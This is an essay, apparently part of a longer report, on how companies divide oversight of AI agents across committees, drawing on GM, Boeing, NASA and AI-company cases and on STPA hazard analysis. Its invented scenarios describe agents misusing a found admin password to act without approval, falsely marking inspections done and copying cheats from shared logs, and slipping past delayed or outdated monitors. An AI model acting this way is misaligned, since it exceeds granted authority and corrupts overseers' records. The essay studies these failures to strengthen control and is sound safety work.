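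In the imaginary company with three committees, the shared record would be part of the messages between agents, which at first had no owner. Assigning those messages to the deployment committee would close that gap, but the committee would also need a way to act between meetings. It could require hidden tests before the system marks any code as accepted, and let an engineer on duty correct a label or remove a cheat from the record.

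## What the cases share, where they differ and which remedies have evidence

Removing a cheat from a shared record deals with one failure in one company. Choosing remedies more generally is easier if we know which gaps caused trouble in the nine cases and whether new boundaries would have closed them.

| Case | Basis of the division | Gaps | Strongest rival explanation | Would a different division have helped? |
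|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects | Component and team | Coordination | Difficult work causes both more communication and more failures | A little at most |
| Windows Vista | Team and manager | None established | Important or complicated files attract many editors | Unclear |
| Aircraft engine and cars | Physical system | Coordination | Highly connected parts are harder to design | A little for cars. For the engine, naming owners for interfaces was more promising |
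| General Motors | Type of problem, with several recall committees | Information, coordination and authority | Ignorance about the airbags, then deliberate delay | Probably not by itself |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Lifecycle stage | Information and coordination, and a narrow ownership gap | Commercial pressure and withheld information | Probably, if one body had reassessed the aircraft and its crew after the redesign |
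| Driving automation | Autonomy level | Close to an ownership gap among regulators in the Tempe crash | The operator's inattention and Uber's poor safety culture | Redefining the levels would not have helped, but a mandatory review of test plans might have |
| AI companies' frameworks | Risk type and lifecycle stage | Possible ownership and information gaps | The frameworks cover only severe risks, and other mandates are not public | Unknown |
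| Hugging Face break-in | Not public | Information, and possibly ownership and coordination | OpenAI left its monitors off | Possibly, but monitoring would have helped more |
| Iyer's scoring model | Type of engineering team | Ownership | Iyer assumed that the owners were missing | Yes in the model, untested in practice |

At General Motors, Boeing and OpenAI, someone knew a fact that the decision-makers did not. At OpenAI, for example, it was that the agents had a message board. Redrawing organizational boundaries would not, by itself, have brought those facts to the decision-makers.

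Few jobs clearly had no owner. The best candidates are the reassessment of the 737 MAX after its redesign and the review of Uber's plan for testing in Arizona. In most other cases, someone had a general duty that covered the problem. Pratt & Whitney's integration teams and GM's Product Investigations had such a duty, but nobody had told them to look for the specific connection that mattered.

The cases differ most in what the responsible people understood. The GM engineers in 2005 thought stalling was just an inconvenience, so better information might have changed their decision. The managers who delayed in 2012 already had the information, so they needed a deadline or someone who could overrule them.

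The accidents are also a biased sample. Investigators studied GM and Boeing because something went wrong there, but most large organizations divide their oversight, and many of them have never had a comparable accident. The studies of software and cars avoid this problem because they include parts that worked well. These studies found effects that were small, inconsistent or hard to separate from the difficulty of the work.

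### A coverage check, as an illustration

A company can't learn from these cases whether its own committees cover a particular failure. It has to compare the failure with their mandates. The following check uses invented mandates and five invented failures:

- Permitted steps that add up to harm: an agent may order parts for up to $500 at a time. In one night, it places 400 orders of $450 each, which cost $180,000.
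- Authority gained during a task: an agent that needs approval to change customer records finds an administrator's password in a file and changes them without asking.
- A silent model update: a supplier changes the model behind a refund agent, which starts to reject valid requests.
- Behaviour that spreads between agents: one agent marks deliveries as inspected without inspecting them, and others copy it from a shared log.
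- A rollback that leaves recipients' actions standing: an agent wrongly flags customers for fraud. The company restores the previous version, but the accounts that employees closed because of the flags stay closed.

Each way of dividing oversight gets two bodies, with a narrow and a broad version of their mandates:

| Split | Body | Narrow mandate | Broad mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | Assistant team, for agents that need approval | Before first use, check each action the agent may take | Answer for whatever the agent does while it is in use |
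| Autonomy level | Autonomy committee, for all other agents | Same | Same |
| Risk type | Security committee | Attacks and misuse of credentials | Any action beyond an agent's permissions |
| Risk type | Fairness committee | Discrimination against customers | Any wrong decision about a customer |
| Lifecycle stage | Release committee | Test each new agent or version | Test each new or changed agent, alone and with the agents it works with |
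| Lifecycle stage | Operations team | Repair agents that stop working | Deal with any harm from an agent in use, including what people did because of it |

The narrow mandates cover almost nothing. With five failures and three splits, there are 15 combinations, and a body has a clear duty in only two of them. The security committee is responsible for the misused password, and the release committee for the updated model. The broad mandates do much better:

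| Failure | Autonomy level | Risk type | Lifecycle stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted steps that add up | Autonomy committee | Nobody | Operations |
| Authority gained during a task | Disputed | Security | Operations |
| Silent model update | Autonomy committee | Fairness | Release and operations |
| Behaviour that spreads | Each body for its own agents, nobody for the spread | Nobody | Release and operations |
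| Rollback | Nobody | Fairness | Operations |

The lifecycle split covers all five failures only because its operations team has the broadest mandate in the table. If the autonomy mandates also included what people did because of an agent, they would cover the closed accounts too. The wording of the mandates therefore affects this result at least as much as the choice of split.

Some problems do depend on the split. The assistant team was responsible for the agent with the password when it started the task, but by the end the agent was acting without approval, which the autonomy committee handles. Each body could therefore say the case was the other's. Requiring the body responsible at the start to keep the case until the other accepts it would settle this. A split by risk type has a different weakness, because the company can't assign a harm it hasn't thought of. Its list included neither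 runaway spending nor false inspection records.

A broad mandate also does not ensure that a body is informed. The operations team may be responsible for the silent update without being told that the supplier changed the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) describes a similar problem inside AI companies. When a company upgrades the model behind its coding agent, the monitors may still be set up for the old model, which immediately leaves a gap in monitoring. The paper also observes that code review assesses one change at a time, so it is poorly suited to detecting harm that builds up over many acceptable changes.

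For each failure that has an owner, the company should therefore ask which alarm would reach the owner and what they could stop. Two people from different committees could fill in the table separately. Where their answers differ, the mandates are probably unclear.

### Reasons to divide oversight

One body with a mandate for everything would pass the coverage check but might do its work badly. Judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes different knowledge from judging which credentials an agent may hold. In the earlier cases, NHTSA's staff did not understand modern airbags well enough to see why GM's had failed, and software modules with more inexpert reviewers tended to have more defects. At the car maker, spreading the least connected subsystems over more sites was associated with slightly fewer design errors, possibly because specialists did the work.

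Division also allows some reviewers to be independent of the developers. Boeing lacked this independence when it judged its own safety assessment of MCAS, and an AI training team that judged its own methods would lack it too.

A separate committee is not enough to make a review independent, though. An AI coding agent usually submits its code with an explanation. According to Carlucci and colleagues, a human reviewer who reads the explanation first will tend to confirm the agent's stated intent instead of evaluating the code independently. Taking more time doesn't solve this, because even a careful reviewer starts from the agent's account. Carlucci and colleagues also describe how the problem develops over months when the agent writes tests and documentation too, so that people end up judging its new work partly by standards it wrote itself.

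In a 1969 essay, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau gave a further reason for having several bodies. He disagreed with government reformers, who usually regarded duplication as waste. He drew on engineering, where a spare part protects a system as long as it does not fail for the same reason as the original. If one committee misses 20 of every 100 dangerous agents, a second that is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes will miss only 4 of those 20. A third such committee reduces the number missed to 0.8. Three ordinary committees can therefore be more reliable than one excellent committee that misses 2.

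This is an argument for overlapping oversight. If security, privacy and deployment committees each review only their own subject, no other committee checks for their mistakes. A company that wants the benefit Landau described needs at least two bodies to examine the same danger, which costs more and makes it less clear who must act.

### When more overseers provide less protection

The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra protection can make a system less safe. He considered proposals to add guards at US nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and gave three reasons why more guards might reduce security. The additional guards may share a weakness or introduce a new one, for instance if one of them helps the attackers (common-mode error). Each guard may leave the work to the others (social shirking). Managers who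 feel safer may take more risks (overcompensation).

The committees in the calculation above show how much the first two matter. Suppose that in 10 of every 100 cases all the committees rely on the same mistaken report and miss the danger, and that each committee still misses 20 in total. Two committees together will then miss about 11, and adding a third reduces this only to about 10. Shirking can be worse. If sharing the job makes each of three committees careless enough to miss 60 of every 100, the three together will miss about 22, more than the 20 that one careful committee would miss alone.

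Evidence for Sagan's argument is mixed. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a security system and found support for common-mode error and social shirking but not overcompensation. A simulation can show that these effects follow from plausible assumptions, but not how strong they are among real guards. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn added that more guards could weaken the feeling of belonging to a team, and cited interviews suggesting that this had happened at some US nuclear plants. But Bunn pointed out, as Sagan acknowledged, that such arguments are only a reason to think carefully about the number of guards and do not show that extra guards bring no benefit. *Redundancy and nuclear security* (Apostolakis, 2004) went further and considered redundancy of little relevance to nuclear security.

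Reasoning from guards to committees is a large step, because committees decide slowly and leave a written record. Shared mistakes are still a realistic danger. In the imaginary company at the start, for example, committees relied on protections that another committee was supposed to check. AI reviewers do not remove the problem, because when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer.

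Shared pressure can weaken several safeguards at once, even if different teams run them. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen in a company that uses coding agents. The same group of leaders and safety staff sets the agents' permissions, the alert thresholds and the rules for reviewing code. Over several months, exceptions to the permissions pile up, someone removes alerts that have never caught anything, and the number of reviewers stays the same while the agents write more code. Each adjustment is reasonable, but all of them reduce safety, so a danger that one safeguard would once have caught may now pass through them all.

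Overlap is therefore most useful when the bodies have different sources of information and record their judgements before seeing each other's. The company should also name the body that must act if they disagree. Without these arrangements, a second reviewer may add little beyond another formal approval.

### One named owner per agent

The easiest remedy is to name one person who must know about every significant change to an agent and answer for what it does. Greiler and colleagues recommended something similar for code at Microsoft. In Iyer's model, adding three owners was enough to move every poorly covered failure out of the lowest band. Neither the recommendation nor the model shows that naming owners reduced failures in a real organization.

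NASA provides some practical evidence, though for large programmes rather than single systems. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) credits the Moon to Mars Program Office with bringing the separate offices of the Artemis lunar programme into one hierarchy and making risk management more effective. The panel had asked NASA to improve its programme management, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice. It also did not compare Artemis with a programme that had kept separate offices.

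NASA's investigation of Boeing's Starliner capsule describes the opposite situation. In June 2024, the capsule was carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station when five thrusters shut down and it temporarily lost full control of its movement. The astronauts returned months later in another company's spacecraft. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reports that investigators found overlapping roles among NASA's Commercial Crew Program, its space station programme and Boeing had made governance unclear. NASA teams outside the crew programme felt excluded from critical decisions, while the crew programme felt overwhelmed by outside advice. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reports that NASA has since clarified roles and responsibilities during missions.

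Unclear roles were one problem, but Aerospace America emphasizes the finding that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews sometimes overrode technical concerns. A single owner with the same wish might have made the same decisions faster.

Named ownership has failed in other ways too. The engineer in charge of GM's ignition switch approved the faulty part and later changed it without giving it a new part number. A named owner is a single point of failure unless someone else can see the changes. As Ivanti's survey suggested, an owner may also be accountable only on paper. An owner needs time, access to logs and the power to stop the agent.

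Assigning an owner to each agent also doesn't cover what happens between agents. In the coverage check, each copying agent could have its own owner while nobody looked at the shared log. The company would need to name an owner for the log too, and for every chain of agents that works as a unit.

### A body for whatever falls between mandates

Another remedy is a body whose mandate covers anything that no other body handles. In principle, this closes every ownership gap. It would have taken on the runaway orders and the false inspection records in the coverage check.

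The closest examples give little reason for confidence. Pratt & Whitney's integration teams did not prevent two costly mistakes at the boundaries between groups, and GM's Vehicle and Process Integration Review did not connect stalling to the airbags. Both bodies could handle only what people recognized and brought to them. Mistakes might have been more frequent without them, but the cases include no comparison to test this.

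Pratt & Whitney later made particular teams responsible for particular interfaces. This suggests a more limited job for a catch-all body, which would handle any unclaimed problem temporarily and assign it to a named committee within a few days. The body would stay responsible for the problem until that committee accepted it, so that a disagreement about mandates did not leave an agent running unsupervised.

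The main drawback of a catch-all body is that it takes up the time of people senior enough to assign work to other committees. Sagan's argument about shirking also applies, because the security committee has less reason to examine a doubtful case itself if it knows that another body will take whatever is left over. The company could limit this by publishing how many cases each committee hands over and how many of those turn out to have been that committee's responsibility. A catch-all body would do nothing about an authority gap if its members could only write recommendations.

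### Hazard analysis of the whole control structure

A catch-all body deals with problems as they arrive, while System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, looks for them in advance. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, so it can reveal dangers even when every part works as designed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold during a landing. The vibration triggers a touchdown signal, and the computer turns off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air.

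Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps. Carlucci and colleagues applied them to a generic AI company whose employees use a coding agent:

1. *Define the losses and hazards.* The analysts first list outcomes that the company wants to prevent, such as losing control over its own code. They then list the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses. In one hazard, the safeguards do not match the abilities or autonomy of the model in use. Reversing a hazard gives a rule that the company must keep, in this case that safeguards must always match the model.
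2. *Draw the control structure.* The diagram shows who controls what and what information comes back. A safety and security team oversees the software engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the engineers and the agent change the company's code.
3. *Find unsafe control actions.* For each command or decision, the analysts ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too early or continue it too long. One unsafe action is shutting down the agent only after it has done harm.
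4. *Explain how each could happen.* The safety team may recognize the danger but need an approval that takes too long. Or the warning may sit in a queue. The analysts turn each explanation into a requirement, such as a time limit for approval.

The question about timing matters because agents act so fast. Carlucci and colleagues ask whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is adequate at that speed. An agent that acts every ten seconds will have taken 180 actions before anyone can respond to the first. Carlucci and colleagues based the scenario on the public documents of companies where monitors reviewed each session after it ended, so code could enter the product before the monitor had assessed it.

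STPA could also help with the failures in the coverage check. Restoring an old model is a control action, and in the fraud example the company stopped it too early, before anyone had reopened the closed accounts. An analyst who asked the standard questions about the rollback would have reason to notice that. The diagram also lists the decisions that need an owner, which the committees' existing mandates cannot do.

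Carlucci and colleagues looked for missing owners more directly with a related method, STECA, which analyses a written plan before anyone examines the running system. They combined several companies' published frameworks, reports and legal duties into one plan for a typical AI developer. Four jobs in it had no named person or team:

- keeping the rules for access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing the quarterly summaries
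- pausing, restricting or rerouting an agent's work
- reporting incidents

The plan named someone who could temporarily expand a model's deployment before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. It also described controls such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands without naming who wrote the policies behind them. As Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, these are gaps in what companies publish. A real company may have someone responsible for each job. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would specify who could pause or end an activity, which is one of the four jobs.

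STPA's results depend on judgement, so different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest many of their scenarios and checked the suggestions themselves, so they regard the results as candidates and not as a complete list. They did not rank the hazards because they had no data on how often each might occur. A company using the results would still have to decide which problems to fix first.

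The analysis also takes considerable work. Carlucci and colleagues kept their diagram simple because a full model of monitoring, code review, access and incident response would have been too dense for their purpose. A company looking for its own gaps would need more of that detail and would have to update the diagram whenever it gave an agent new powers. Beginners can get stuck on the fourth step, which is one reason Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure for writing scenarios and checking for missing ones.

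The evidence that STPA can find gaps is stronger than the evidence that it prevents accidents. The study of AI companies identified plausible hazards that tests of a model alone would miss, but it could not confirm that any of them occur in practice. STPA also doesn't change who has authority. If a company's analysts had found the danger of running tests without monitors, someone with the authority to delay the tests would still have had to do so.

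### An independent technical authority

NASA gave a separate body the power to insist on technical requirements after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers of them. Programme managers would remain responsible for cost and schedule, but they could no longer waive a requirement to avoid delaying a launch.

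This is the only one of the four remedies aimed mainly at authority gaps. At GM, such a body could have supported the Cobalt performance manager against the business case. At an AI company, it might require monitors in every test where agents use tools, and let the team running a test switch them off only with a signed waiver. OpenAI might still have granted a waiver for its hacking tests, but it would have had to decide explicitly whether to run them without monitors, and investigators could later have seen who accepted the risk and why.

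NASA's history shows how hard it is to keep a safety body strong. The agency set up a strong system safety programme after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. By the time of the Columbia accident, most of its important functions had disappeared or moved to contractors, according to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld's *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*. NASA had also reorganized after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the agency had never fixed the institutional causes of that disaster. In its first briefings to the board, NASA described a safety culture in which any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found a much weaker safety organization than it had expected.

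In the more recent Starliner case, the capsule's propulsion system could not tolerate two faults during the burn that brings it out of orbit, although NASA required it to. The flaw had existed since early in the design, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed flight. The investigators also blamed NASA's hands-off contract with Boeing, which limited what the agency knew about the capsule's development. An authority cannot enforce a requirement without knowing that the design fails to meet it, so NASA may have had too little information as well as too little independence. These findings do not establish how well the technical authority itself performed, and the flight might have been riskier without it.

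In its February 2026 report, NASA's safety panel listed four conditions for a technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) adds that the panel worried about staff losses, changes of leadership and uncertain budgets. An AI company with a technical authority would have similar difficulties. It would have to pay experts who do not work on its products, give them access to confidential research and accept delays when they refuse a waiver. If the product team controlled their budget or promotions, the experts would have formal authority but little independence.

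The evidence for a technical authority therefore comes mostly from plausible diagnoses of earlier disasters, not from a measured reduction in accidents. The authority also depends on the other remedies, because someone has to bring it the facts and someone has to discover which requirements are missing. A company could use STPA to find the requirements, name an owner for each agent to report departures from them, and let the authority decide on waivers. An AI company could try this first with agents that can move money, delete data or change the company's code, where a delayed decision usually does less harm than a mistake.
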